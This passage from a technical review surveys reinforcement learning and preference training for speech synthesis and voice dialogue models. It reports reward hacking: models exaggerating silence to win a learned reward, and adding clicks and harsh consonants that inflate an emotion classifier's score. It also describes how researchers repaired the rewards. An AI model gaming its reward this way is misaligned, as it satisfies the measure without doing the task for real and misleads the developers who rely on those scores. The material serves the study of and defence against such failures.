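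In Alibaba's experiments, the most accurate combination included the length penalty and lowered the Chinese error rate from 4.28% to 3.33%. It also used DiffRO's direct gradients, but only on readings with above-average rewards. Some of the bad readings repeated the same token and never stopped, and learning from them made the combination worse than DiffRO alone. GRPO without this filter improved at first, then deteriorated rapidly after about 1,500 steps.

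In *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) aimed partly for slow speech. Older people tire quickly in preference tests, so the team asked healthcare professionals in Hong Kong to demonstrate how they speak to older people. The professionals recorded 125 texts twice, once for an older listener and once like a newsreader. The team trained a reward model to prefer the first style and combined this learned reward with a computed reward for correct Cantonese syllables.

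GRPO on this reward exaggerated the style. The professionals' recordings averaged 19.3 seconds, with 5.4 seconds of silence, while the model's versions averaged 27.6 seconds, with 11.5 seconds of silence. Eight people aged 66 to 83 rated the model's versions 2.70 on a five-point scale. The same model had scored 3.55 before GRPO, after fine-tuning on the professionals' recordings. In one example, the reward model gave two generated versions 3.50 and 3.67 but the professional's recording only 2.67, so a higher reward no longer meant a closer imitation.

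To correct the reward model, Han and colleagues retrained it on the speech it had scored too highly. They labelled the new outputs as better than the neutral examples but worse than the professionals' recordings, updated the reward model, and repeated the process five times. Silence fell to 6.0 seconds and the rating recovered to 3.54, the same as before reinforcement learning. They then generated speech from 5,000 additional sentences to broaden the reward model's training data, and the rating rose to 3.78, compared with 3.45 for the recordings.

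Han and colleagues report that the final model scored significantly higher than every other version. The older listeners' ratings support the repair, which raised the score by 0.84 points, more strongly than the final model's 0.23-point gain over plain fine-tuning. The test used only ten utterances per system.

### Emotion at the expense of clear speech

A model trained on an emotion reward can learn a different shortcut. In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained CosyVoice 2 with DiffRO to express five emotions and noticed mouth clicks and harsh "p" and "t" sounds in the output. These noises raised the emotion classifier's score without making the voice more emotional. DiffRO may be especially prone to this problem because its gradients indicate exactly which token changes will raise the score.

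Their remedy makes the classifier harder to fool. During fine-tuning, they changed its training data in three ways:

- Softer labels discourage extreme confidence. A recording labelled "angry" counts as 92% angry and 2% each of the other four emotions.
- Mixed recordings contain a segment of another clip at a random volume, and the label is mixed in proportion to the segment's energy and length. A brief noise should then change the score only a little.
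- Adversarial examples shift the classifier's internal features in the direction that most increases its error, and the classifier learns to give the right answer anyway.

Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated 50 utterances from each system. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 3.52 for emotion and 3.72 for naturalness. DiffRO scored 3.65 and 3.61 with the ordinary classifier, and 3.78 and 3.81 with the hardened one. Listeners thus rated DiffRO with the hardened classifier highest on both measures, although the margins of error for emotion overlap. It is less certain that DiffRO with the ordinary classifier reduced naturalness. Wang and colleagues call its naturalness substantially lower than that of fine-tuning, but the difference of 0.11 points is smaller than DiffRO's own margin of error, 0.13.

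The loss of intelligibility is much clearer in *HPRO* (Nie, Xing and colleagues, 2026). When they rewarded CosyVoice 2 only for emotion, with no reward for content, its word error rate reached 13.61%, compared with 4.02% with both kinds of reward and 3.80% with only the content rewards. The emotion-only model did not become more expressive. It scored 0.584 on an external measure of emotional similarity, below the 0.641 of the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning.

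Nie and colleagues argue that the conflict arises because the same tokens carry words and emotion. Their reward model therefore splits the speech tokens into a content stream, which a recogniser supervises, and a style stream, which an emotion classifier supervises. Training starts with rewards for short slices of audio, then adds rewards for words and finally for the emotion of the whole sentence.

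The split may not be essential. A version that rewarded content and whole-sentence emotion, without the slice-level or word-level emotion rewards, had an error rate of 4.35%, so keeping a content reward prevented most of the damage. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) sets the entire reward to zero when the CER exceeds a threshold, so that expressiveness cannot make up for unintelligible speech.

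The listening test does not settle whether HPRO improved expression. Eighteen people rated its speech 4.17 for naturalness and 3.65 for emotion, compared with 4.09 and 3.53 for the original CosyVoice 2. Nie and colleagues report only standard deviations for these ratings, of 0.26 to 0.40 points. Listeners also did not rate CosyVoice 2 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same emotional data, so any gain could have come from the data instead of the rewards.

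### Whether prosody can be scored automatically

Shin and colleagues state in their paper's title that prosody has no verifiable reward. In *EmphTTS*, Li, Silas and colleagues (2026) cite that paper's result and respond by directly rewarding one aspect of prosody, emphasis. The user marks the word to stress, and a detector called WhiStress checks whether the stress is in the right place, so emphasis can be checked in much the same way as the words.

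The reward is speaker similarity plus balanced accuracy, minus three times the WER. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of marked words that the detector classifies as stressed and the share of unmarked words that it classifies as unstressed. If only "Thursday" is marked for stress in "I thought you were coming on Thursday", a flat reading gets six of the seven words right, or 86%. Its balanced accuracy is only 50%, because "Thursday" alone accounts for half the score.

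Like DMOSpeech 2, EmphTTS uses GRPO to train only the network that chooses the total duration. On an emphasis test scored by a different detector, GRPO raised the system's F1 score, which combines missed words with false alarms, from 0.67 to 0.75. A simpler version with no duration network scored 0.70, or 0.71 when slowed by 10%, so slower speech alone does not explain the improvement.

Li and colleagues then asked listeners which of two clips placed the emphasis better, and collected 25 valid sets of answers:

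| EmphTTS compared with | EmphTTS preferred | Other system preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Same system before GRPO | 43.7% | 30.0% |
| Simpler version, slowed by 10% | 41.7% | 31.7% |
| Simpler version, normal speed | 35.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-TTS | 45.7% | 44.8% |
| CosyVoice 3 | 56.0% | 37.7% |

Listeners confirmed that GRPO improved the duration network. They did not clearly prefer the result to the simpler version at normal speed, which has no duration network, so GRPO may mostly have repaired a component that had made the system worse. They also did not prefer it to Qwen3-TTS, which had a much lower F1 score of 0.63. Li and colleagues suggest that overall sound quality also influenced the choices. In a separate test, listeners rated EmphTTS about one point less human-like than real recordings on a scale from −3 to 3, and rated Qwen3-TTS about as human-like as the recordings.

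Zhong and colleagues also scored pauses, using patterns from a language model, and their listeners rated the result higher. Alibaba's reward for Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS includes plausible pause timing too. Xiang and colleagues add a diversity term to discourage mechanical speech, the failure in the Korean study. *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* describes one way to measure diversity, as the variation in pitch plus the average difference between the token sequences in a group. This term slightly worsened the error rate. The paper states that the version with it did best in subjective evaluation but gives no figures. Zhong and colleagues instead discouraged variety by penalising high entropy, and their listeners also approved, so more variety is not always better.

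These rewards show that prosody can be scored automatically when the target is specified in advance. Emphasis and pauses can be checked this way because a user or a language model specifies them beforehand. But nobody specifies the full melody of a sentence, and a measure of pitch variation can't distinguish lively speech from erratic speech. To judge melody, developers need human choices or a judge trained on them, such as GSRM.

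Another possible standard is a recording of a person saying the same sentence. *Beyond Speech Captions* (2026) describes a language model that writes a one-sentence instruction on speaking style for each turn of a conversation. The reward is the probability that a frozen TTS model assigns to the real speaker's recording, given that instruction. The instructions produced significant gains in 38 of 40 acoustic comparisons. But the recording shows only one speaker's delivery, so an instruction that leads to a different but equally suitable delivery would receive a lower reward.

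## What developers report about production systems

Technical reports from speech companies show which methods developers use at scale. They are less informative about how well each method works, because a new system usually has a new tokenizer and more data as well as a new round of reinforcement learning. Few developers report both a comparison of the same model before and after that round, which is needed to isolate its effect, and listeners' judgments, which are needed to tell whether the speech improved or only the scores did.

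### Accuracy before and after

ByteDance's *Seed-TTS* (2024) introduced a family of models whose speech its developers called virtually indistinguishable from a person's. *CosyVoice 3* cites it as evidence that reinforcement learning improves generated speech, although ByteDance's developers had found that a model can score better with a speech recogniser by speaking more slowly. ByteDance's test set, Seed-TTS-Eval, contains English, ordinary Chinese and difficult Chinese sentences, and became the usual benchmark for later systems.

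For CosyVoice 3, Alibaba's developers used DiffRO, so the reward came from a recogniser that reads speech tokens, and no listener took part. To keep the model close to its starting point, they compared the probabilities of all possible tokens at every step:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_t \sum_k P_\theta(y_t = k)\,\log\frac{P_\theta(y_t = k)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t = k)}$$

This uses more information than a comparison of the sampled tokens alone, and it costs little because both models calculate these probabilities anyway.

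The paper gives results before and after this stage. It also lists Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni with and without reinforcement learning. A newer report, *Tenlai-TTS 2.0* (2026), has a similar comparison for a system that generates continuous representations instead of discrete tokens:

| Seed-TTS-Eval, before → after | Chinese CER (%) | English WER (%) | Difficult Chinese CER (%) | English speaker similarity |
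|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 1.70 → 1.42 | 2.72 → 2.33 | 7.97 → 6.54 | 0.632 → 0.641 |
| CosyVoice 3, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.16 → 0.75 | 2.02 → 1.76 | 6.08 → 5.09 | 0.718 → 0.695 |
| CosyVoice 3, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.12 → 0.71 | 2.21 → 1.45 | 5.83 → 5.66 | 0.720 → 0.695 |
| Tenlai-TTS 2.0 | 0.74 → 0.77 | 1.27 → 1.08 | 7.08 → 6.29 | 0.744 → 0.766 |

Errors fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons for CosyVoice 3. Its developers report a relative improvement of 12% to 35%, but the larger model improved by only 3% on difficult Chinese.

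The gains were larger in languages where the model had been weak. On a separate test in nine languages, the smaller CosyVoice 3 model's error rate fell from 12.8% to 4.0% in Korean and from 10.4% to 5.2% in Japanese. Averaged over the nine languages, the smaller model's rate fell from 7.8% to 4.3%, and the larger model's from 6.9% to 4.2%. Reinforcement learning therefore reduced errors more than a threefold increase in model size did, and it left the two models with nearly the same error rate.

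Both sizes of CosyVoice 3 became slightly worse at copying voices, with speaker similarity falling by 0.006 to 0.025 on all three parts of Seed-TTS-Eval. When the developers applied DiffRO to the older CosyVoice 2, similarity on difficult English sentences fell further, from 0.667 to 0.624. A reward for correct words does not train the model to preserve the voice. Similarity rose for Qwen2.5-Omni and Tenlai-TTS 2.0, so the loss is not inevitable. Tenlai's developers ran reinforcement learning on a curated subset of high-quality data, which may explain part of their gain.

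Alibaba's developers also trained a version of CosyVoice 3 with a reward for emotion. On sentences whose wording did not match the requested emotion, an automatic classifier recognised happiness in 98% of the outputs, up from 64%. The rate rose from 48% to 68% for anger, but only from 44% to 50% for sadness.

None of these figures shows whether people preferred the result. For CosyVoice 3, ten native speakers rated each of 200 Chinese and English sentences. The test compared the two model sizes with CosyVoice 2 and human speech, but it did not compare either size with and without reinforcement learning.

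### The reward for Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS

Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, from July 2026, has a more elaborate recipe, with two stages of reinforcement learning. In the first, Xiang and colleagues train the language model and freeze the acoustic model and vocoder. Each output $i$ receives the reward

$$R_i = \lambda_{\mathrm{content}} R_{\mathrm{content},i} + \lambda_{\mathrm{dur}} R_{\mathrm{dur},i} + \lambda_{\mathrm{div}} R_{\mathrm{div},i} + \lambda_{\mathrm{prosody}} R_{\mathrm{prosody},i}$$

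where the $\lambda$ values are weights. Software computes all four terms from the speech tokens, so training needs neither listeners nor finished audio.

The content term uses a recogniser to penalise wrong or missing words. On its own, it could push the model towards slow speech, so the duration term penalises outputs of unusual length. Flat delivery like the Korean call-centre model's could satisfy both terms, so the diversity term discourages it. But a reading that differs from the others can still pause in the middle of "Thursday" or go back to repeat "coming". The prosody term therefore rewards steady progress through the text and plausible pauses.

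Some outputs are so abnormal that they would distort training. Suppose that three normal readings of a sentence score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and a fourth repeats itself endlessly and scores −5. GRPO's formula then gives these advantages:

| Reading | Reward | Advantage with the runaway reading | Advantage without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.58 | 0 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.54 | −1.22 |
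| Runaway | −5 | −1.73 | – |

When the group includes the runaway reading, training encourages A, B and C almost equally, so the model learns little about which is best. Xiang and colleagues exclude outputs that repeat themselves or lack an end marker from the GRPO updates. This restores the contrast between the normal readings if those outputs are removed before the group's mean and standard deviation are calculated.

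They also add DiffRO to GRPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GRPO}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{diff}}\,\mathcal{L}^{+}_{\mathrm{DiffRO}}$$

DiffRO's gradient differs from token to token, so it can correct the specific token that spoiled a word. GRPO can't do this because it assigns a single advantage to the whole reading. The plus sign means that DiffRO applies only to readings with an advantage of zero or more. Without this filter, DiffRO would refine the words of a bad reading while GRPO made that reading less likely. Alibaba's developers had already found such a filter necessary in earlier experiments.

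The four-part reward does not measure whether speech follows an instruction or is in the right dialect. A recogniser might even mark correct dialect pronunciation as an error. Xiang and colleagues therefore leave instructions, inline style tags and dialects out of the first phase. In a second phase, they add dialect samples and a reward from a dialect classifier.

The second stage of reinforcement learning trains the acoustic model and freezes the language model. To give flow matching the randomness that GRPO needs, the developers add fresh noise at each step:

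$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2(1-t)}\big(t\,v_\theta - x_t\big)\Big]\Delta t + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \sigma_t = a\sqrt{\frac{1-t}{t}}$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the predicted direction, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $a$ sets how much the outputs vary. The extra term in the square brackets compensates for the added noise, so the outputs as a whole keep the same distribution. The noise is strongest in the early steps, and the developers limit both the noise and the training to those steps.

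The reward for this stage combines speaker similarity, intelligibility and DNSMOS. The developers divide each by its standard deviation across the batch so that none dominates. Rewarding similarity at this stage might make up for similarity lost during language model training, as happened with CosyVoice 3.

### Comparisons with the previous generation

Xiang and colleagues do not compare Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS before and after either stage. They do compare it with the larger CosyVoice 3 model, but the figures they use are the ones from before that model's reinforcement learning. Adding the later figures from *CosyVoice 3* changes the picture:

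| Error rate (%) | CosyVoice 3 before reinforcement learning | CosyVoice 3 after | Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.12 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| English | 2.21 | 1.45 | 1.54 |
| Difficult Chinese | 5.83 | 5.66 | 7.00 |
| Average of nine languages | 6.89 | 4.23 | 4.67 |
| Average with a voice sample in another language | 10.09 | 5.55 | 4.05 |

Xiang and colleagues report that errors fell by about 60% on the last test. The reduction is 27% compared with the version of CosyVoice 3 that had also gone through reinforcement learning. The older model made fewer errors on the other four tests.

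The higher error rates may be deliberate. Xiang and colleagues write that pushing error rates lower consistently made the speech less natural and expressive, so they aimed for a balance. They have production experience, and their observation agrees with the Korean study, but they publish no measurements to support it.

Xiang and colleagues' listening test favoured the new system. People compared it with an unnamed previous-generation system on instructions about emotion, speed, role and style. The new system won 44.8% of comparisons on following the instruction, against 30.9% for the old one, and 55.6% against 42.9% on natural prosody. The new system differs in its tokenizer, training data and joint training of its two models, so it is unclear how much of the difference, if any, comes from reinforcement learning. They also don't report how many people voted.

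The dialect results are good, but they also don't show what the classifier's reward contributed, because they don't include ratings from before the dialect stage. Three native speakers judged every utterance in a test of 20 Chinese dialects. For dialect authenticity, 66.7% of the ratings were "perfect" and another 31.5% were in the next category, for mild errors.

The developers used Gemini-2.5-Pro instead of listeners to evaluate zero-shot voice cloning with instructions. It scored the new system 78.9 out of 100 on Chinese and 80.5 on English, compared with 75.9 and 64.1 for CosyVoice 3. On complex instructions, Gemini's judgments matched people's on only 56.7% of yes-or-no criteria. A blind review found both answers defensible for about a third of the disputed criteria, but the agreement is still too low for the three-point lead on Chinese to mean much.

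### Training a model to stop

Xiang and colleagues discard runaway outputs, while *GEPARD* (Pavlov, Abdurazakov and Bakashov, 2026) uses them as the rejected examples in DPO. The GEPARD model, from the company nineninesix.ai, is for voice agents that have to answer quickly and serve many users at once. An early version failed 91.5% of the time in a test with eight short inputs such as "Hello" and "Yes!", four voices and 50 attempts each. More than a third of the attempts produced no finished audio within ten seconds, and many repeated the word over and over.

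GEPARD has no end marker among its speech tokens. Instead, a separate output called the stop head gives a probability of stopping at each frame. Out of 80 attempts, 21 stopped correctly, 28 stopped late and 31 never stopped. A lower threshold would not have helped, because the probability in the runaway sections was below 0.01 on 99.67% of frames and never between 0.1 and 0.5. These measurements ruled out the developers' first suspicion, that the probability was narrowly missing its threshold.

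Pavlov and colleagues concluded that the main network caused the failures. Its input starts with eight tokens that describe the voice, and these seem to outweigh a text of only one or two tokens. Two findings support this explanation. Repeating the text in the input reduced failures from 18.8% with 12 text tokens to 5.0% with 13. Classifier-free guidance towards the text raised the success rate for one difficult voice from 7.5% to 48.8%. But guidance runs the model twice per frame, which takes too much computation for the live service.

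The developers used DPO to train some of this benefit into the model. For each text, the model generated eight outputs, and software scored them on word errors in Whisper's transcript, speaker similarity and length. The developers paired the best acceptable output with the worst one if their scores differed enough, without having listeners judge the pairs. For difficult voices, where every ordinary attempt might fail, they used guidance to generate a good example.

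The length penalty has to apply to outputs that are too short as well as those that are too long, because a model penalized only for long outputs can learn to stop at the first frame.

The likelihood of an output $y$ with $T$ frames also has to include the decisions to continue or stop:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\sum_{c=1}^{32}\log p_c\big(y_t^{(c)}\big) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-2}\log(1-p_{\mathrm{stop},t}) + \mathbb{I}\,\log p_{\mathrm{stop},T-1}$$

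The first part covers the 32 audio codes in each frame, the second covers every decision to continue, and the third covers the final decision to stop. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the model stopped by itself and 0 if the software cut it off, so the third part doesn't count for a runaway output. Length normalisation also matters here, because a ten-second failure has 215 frames and a correct "Yes!" has perhaps 15.

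Pavlov and colleagues call the stop terms mandatory, but these terms provide only a weak signal when the model gives stopping a very low probability. The derivative of $\log(1-p_{\mathrm{stop}})$ with respect to the stop head's raw output is $-p_{\mathrm{stop}}$, or about −0.0001 on a typical runaway frame. Most of the correction probably comes through the audio codes, which would fit the diagnosis that the main network causes the problem.

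On the hardest test, which used one-word inputs and five difficult voices, the share of clean outputs rose from 26.8% before DPO to 52.9%, 63.5% and 67.1% after one, two and three rounds. The model before DPO had reached 64.8% with guidance, so DPO gave about the same benefit in a single pass. The developers released the second-round model because the third-round model did worse on types of text that the preference pairs did not cover, such as web addresses and emotional sentences.

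An earlier series of DPO rounds used only five voices, and its benefit disappeared on a new voice. Training on 50 voices and sometimes hiding the voice tokens cut the failure rate on new voices from 49% to 2.5%, although one voice remained unstable.

Most of this improvement would not have shown up on Seed-TTS-Eval, because its English sentences all have at least three words. On that benchmark, GEPARD's speaker similarity was only 0.585, while six other open systems scored between 0.79 and 0.87. DPO could not fix this because the developers froze the component that encodes the voice.

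### Rewarding differences in prosody

Ranking two readings with the same words, voice and length is much harder than detecting a runaway output, but GRPO can learn from them only if they are ranked. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model*, which describes the 0.6-billion-parameter Audio8-TTS. They first trained it with GRPO on word errors and speaker similarity, then added a learned judge of prosody, which they call a realism critic.

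Here people supplied the preference, but only indirectly. In a private blind study, listeners compared six public TTS systems reading the same sentences in the same voices. The developers used the votes to rank the systems and put human recordings at the top. They trained the critic on outputs from four of the systems and kept the other two for testing.

The critic compares each generated reading with a recording of a person saying the same sentence. It uses features from WavLM, a pretrained speech model, along with pitch, energy and voicing. Its score approaches zero as the reading gets closer to the recording and can fall to −30. The critic needs a matching recording for each sentence, so it lacks a major advantage of a speech recogniser's reward, which requires only text.

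A critic trained this way could learn to recognise each system by its sound. To discourage this, Cai and colleagues made extra versions of each clip with progressively shorter pauses, down to none. They trained the critic to lower its score as the pauses shrank, and to give all systems similar scores once the pauses were gone. They reasoned that any remaining difference in scores might come from a system's recognisable sound.

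But clips without pauses can still differ in melody and stress, which are also part of prosody. Training the critic to ignore those differences could make it depend too much on pauses. A second part of the training counters this by preserving the listeners' ranking. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled examples isolate only the timing of pauses.

On new sentences, the critic ranked the four training systems correctly and placed the two unfamiliar systems at about the right level. This test compares whole systems, and the training labels also treat a better system's clip as probably better than a worse system's clip, regardless of which clip listeners would have preferred for that sentence. GRPO requires the critic to make harder comparisons, because all the readings in a group come from one model. Cai and colleagues do not report how often the critic agrees with listeners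 on such readings.

To combine the critic's score with the reward for words and voice, Cai and colleagues normalise each separately within the group. They set a minimum for the divisor so that this does not inflate trivial differences:

$$q_i = \frac{s_i^{\mathrm{fid}} - \bar s^{\mathrm{fid}}}{\max(\sigma^{\mathrm{fid}},\,0.005)} + \frac{s_i^{\mathrm{pros}} - \bar s^{\mathrm{pros}}}{\max(\sigma^{\mathrm{pros}},\,0.3)}$$

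Here $s^{\mathrm{fid}}$ is the score for words and voice, $s^{\mathrm{pros}}$ is the critic's score, and the bars and $\sigma$ denote means and standard deviations within the group. If the critic's scores have a standard deviation of only 0.03, the critic's term has a tenth of its usual spread. The minimums keep a nearly constant score from outweighing a more informative one. When both scores are nearly constant, the minimums don't solve the problem, because GRPO divides $q_i$ by its own standard deviation, which enlarges the small differences again.

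The critic gives higher scores to speech with its pauses intact, so it could also lead the model to produce longer outputs. The developers penalized outputs more than 35% longer than the human recording, and the average duration stayed within 6% of its starting value.

Cai and colleagues report results after each stage:

| | Fine-tuning | GRPO on words and voice | GRPO with the critic added |
|---|---|---|---|
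| Error rate, nine main languages (%) | 5.41 | 5.01 | 4.86 |
| Speaker similarity, nine main languages | 0.639 | 0.643 | 0.661 |
| Error rate, 13 other languages (%) | 22.36 | 22.53 | 20.77 |
| Speaker similarity, 13 other languages | 0.638 | 0.637 | 0.679 |

The last stage used only Chinese and English prompts but improved the averages for the other languages too. The critic may not account for all of the improvement, because this stage also continued to reward correct words and a similar voice. A control run with the same amount of extra training but no critic would have shown how much the critic contributed.

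In a blind listening study, the final model received a substantially higher Elo rating than the two earlier versions, which had similar ratings. Training on words and voice had lowered the error rate without making listeners like the speech more. The Alibaba reports lack this kind of stage-by-stage comparison. However, Cai and colleagues do not publish the ratings or the number of listeners and votes, so nobody outside the company can judge how large or certain the improvement is.

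## Preference training of models that converse by voice

A TTS model receives its words from the user, whereas a spoken dialogue model determines the words, the delivery and when to start speaking. A listener may therefore prefer one reply to another for any of these reasons.

Suppose a user who sounds upset says, "I missed the last train. How do I get home?" Reply A correctly names a night bus but sounds cheerful. Reply B sounds sympathetic but names a bus that stopped running an hour ago. Most people would choose A. DPO then makes all of A's tokens more likely, including those that carry the cheerful tone, and makes B's sympathetic tone less likely.

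As a simplification, treat the reward as a sum:

$$r = r_{\mathrm{content}} + r_{\mathrm{delivery}} + r_{\mathrm{timing}}$$

If response A leads response B by 2 on content, trails by 1 on delivery and ties on timing, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a 73% chance of winning. The chance would also be 73% if A led by 1 on content and tied on delivery and timing, so even a thousand votes on this pair could not distinguish the two cases.

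A large dataset helps if tone and accuracy vary independently. Sympathetic replies then win more often than equally accurate cheerful ones, and the model can learn from the difference. But if the model tends to sound cheerful when it knows the answer, more such pairs will only reinforce the cheerfulness. The listening results from GSRM's online training are similarly hard to interpret because its reward covered wording and intonation together. Developers have tried to reduce the problem by comparing replies that differ in one respect, scoring each quality separately, or training only some of the tokens.

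### Ranking replies by their meaning

*Align-SLM* (Lin, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2024) trained a speech model by judging only the content of what it said. The researchers started from TWIST, which continues a recording using only speech tokens. Its continuations were often repetitive or irrelevant. They gave it about three seconds of an audiobook, sampled several continuations and transcribed them with Whisper. Mistral 7B, a text model, then scored each transcript from 1 to 5 for how likely and meaningful it was as a continuation.

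Continuations that scored at least 3 could serve as chosen outputs for DPO, and those that scored 1 or were too repetitive could serve as rejected outputs. A second round used new samples from the trained model and raised the thresholds to 4 for chosen outputs and 2 for rejected ones.

The team also tried ranking by perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a language model. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter model this way cut its perplexity from 114.9 to 52.1, but its accuracy at recognising the right ending to a spoken story fell from 69.7% to 67.7%. Ranking by Mistral's scores instead raised accuracy to 74.2%.

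Listeners confirmed the improvement in meaning. Ten people rated each continuation of 100 prompts, and the seven-billion-parameter model's average rating rose from 3.48 to 3.73 out of 5 after two rounds of training. The audiobooks' own continuations, converted into the same tokens and back into speech, scored 3.50. Lin and colleagues suggest that these passages depended on earlier parts of the book, which the raters had not heard.

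Training could have produced noisy speech that still scored well with the recogniser and the language model. The team checked for this with a predicted MOS, which rose from 3.80 to 4.09 for the larger model and from 3.99 to 4.05 for the smaller one. No listeners rated the sound quality, so this is weak evidence that it did not fall. The model had little control over delivery anyway, because its tokens mainly record content and the tokenizer merges identical neighbouring tokens, which discards much of the timing. Align-SLM therefore largely avoids the credit problem, but it can't teach a model delivery.

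### Learning when to speak

Moshi, from the French laboratory Kyutai, listens and speaks at the same time, so it can interrupt people or leave them waiting. For *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) collected Moshi's mistakes from live conversations with a large group of users. They transcribed the conversations with a timestamp for each word and discarded the users' audio for privacy.

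Mistral Large 2, a text model, scored Moshi's replies on helpfulness, safety, accuracy, instruction following, tone, interruptions and failures to respond, and wrote better replies where needed. Users supplied the conversations but never chose between two replies, so the preference judgments came from the text model.

When Moshi talked over the user, the interruption became the rejected output, and the chosen output began after the user had finished. If the original words were adequate, the team kept them, so the pair differed only in timing. When Moshi stayed silent, the silence became the rejected output and a newly written answer the chosen one. The team also used software to find both faults because language models are unreliable at judging timestamps. A TTS model then recreated the users' speech with its original timing and voiced the new replies.

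At each of 12.5 steps per second, Moshi predicts one text token and eight audio codes. The log-probability of a reply therefore has two parts:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \Big[\log \pi(T_t \mid \text{past}) + \sum_{q=1}^{8} \log \pi(A_{t,q} \mid \text{past}, T_t)\Big]$$

Here $T_t$ is the text token at step $t$, $A_{t,q}$ is audio code $q$, and "past" includes everything both speakers have said so far. A ten-second reply has 125 text tokens and 1,000 audio codes, so the audio can outweigh the text even when the preference was about the words. Wu and colleagues left the audio part out of the DPO loss. The model could still learn timing from the text stream, which contains padding tokens whenever Moshi has no word to output.

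Average accuracy on three spoken question-answering tests rose from 36.1% to 39.2% with this text-only loss, but fell to 35.5% when the loss included the audio. The team points out that the chosen replies did not necessarily sound better than the rejected ones, so training on the audio may have rewarded irrelevant differences. Length normalisation also mattered, since ordinary DPO reached only 36.2%.

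Different kinds of pair had very different effects:

| Training pairs | Question answering (%) | ALERT (%) | XSTest (%) | Words before a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Moshi) | 36.1 | 80.0 | 61.8 | 20.8 |
| Content only | 36.7 | 79.9 | 55.4 | 26.5 |
| Interruptions only | 37.2 | 83.1 | 57.1 | 26.1 |
| Silences only | 39.4 | 84.5 | 69.8 | 88.5 |
| All pairs with unique contexts | 39.8 | 84.2 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
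| Final mix | 39.2 | 85.3 | 70.4 | 51.4 |

ALERT and XSTest are safety tests. The last column counts the words that the model produced before it reached 20 padding tokens.

Training on preference pairs about silence improved factual answers more than training on pairs about content. In every silence pair, the preferred response is the one that speaks, so the model probably learned to respond more readily and say more, giving it more chances to state the right answer. It also learned to talk with far fewer pauses. The final training mix contains fewer silence pairs. For live conversations, the developers also adjusted the padding, choosing the setting by trying the model out.

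Timing can also distort measurements of content. According to *M3-DuplexBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that listen and speak at once, Moshi tends to open with a greeting that may overlap the user's first words. Adding five seconds of silence before the user spoke raised the share of turns Moshi correctly took from 42.3% to 88.8%, and lowered the share of mid-sentence pauses in which it wrongly started talking from 39.8% to 18.8%. Its replies also became more relevant and consistent, without any retraining. A better content score after training on timing therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has more knowledge.

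For the human evaluation, people talked to the original and the trained Moshi for between 30 seconds and just over two minutes. Other people then rated transcripts of 99 conversations per model. In conversations of about 30 seconds, the trained model scored higher on coherence, engagement and relevance. In longer conversations, it still scored higher on engagement, but coherence and relevance no longer improved consistently. Wu and colleagues note that their preference pairs mostly concerned the first bad reply in a conversation.

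These ratings do not measure how Moshi sounds, because the raters never heard it. They are also an imperfect substitute for listeners' ratings of content, because readers and listeners often preferred different answers in the annotation studies.

The team checked pronunciation by comparing Moshi's text with Whisper's transcript of its speech. The mismatch fell from 5.70% to 4.89% after training. It rose from 3.78% to 5.88% for a version of Moshi with another voice, trained on the same preference pairs. That version also spoke 91 words before a pause, up from 19, so pairs made for one voice can cause problems in another.

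A 2026 successor, Kyutai's *moshika rl seamless*, replaces the mixed pairs with separate GRPO rewards for handling pauses, taking turns, giving short acknowledgements such as "mm-hm" and coping with interruptions. A language model provides a further reward, intended to keep the responses from getting worse as their timing changes.

### Replies that fit the user's tone

Good delivery in a conversation depends on how the other person sounds. *WavReward* (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge model that takes the audio of both the user and the reply as input. Each question in the dataset has replies at three levels. Replies with the wrong content score lowest, replies with the right content but the wrong tone score in the middle, and replies with both right score highest. Human experts rated the 30,000 dialogues in the dataset from 1 to 5.

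Scores of this kind could solve the problem in the missed-train example. Suppose the model also produces reply C, which names the right bus in a sympathetic voice, and that B scores 1, A scores 3 and C scores 5. GRPO then gives them advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22 respectively. Training does not reinforce A, the correct but cheerful reply, whereas a comparison of only A and B would have rewarded its tone. This works only if the model sometimes produces a reply like C.

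WavReward reached 91.5% accuracy, compared with 55.1% for Qwen2.5-Omni without this training. Part of the difference may reflect how clearly the dataset separates its levels. When a user asks for an answer about American history in a happy voice, an angry answer is much easier to mark down than a slightly impatient one.

*ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder test, built from sentences whose meaning depends on the speaker's voice. For example, "It looks like you've outdone yourself with these answers!" calls for thanks if the user is sincere and an apology if sarcastic. Each sentence appears in two such versions, so a model that ignores the voice will tend to get one of them wrong.

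Automatic judges can make the same mistake. The team found that audio models often inferred tone from the words, so they built a judge from separate components. Whisper transcribes both speakers. Classifiers identify the user's emotion, sarcasm, age and gender, and another model describes the tone of the reply. A text model then scores the match from 1 to 5. The team trained the classifiers on the same sentences spoken in different ways to stop them from relying on the words.

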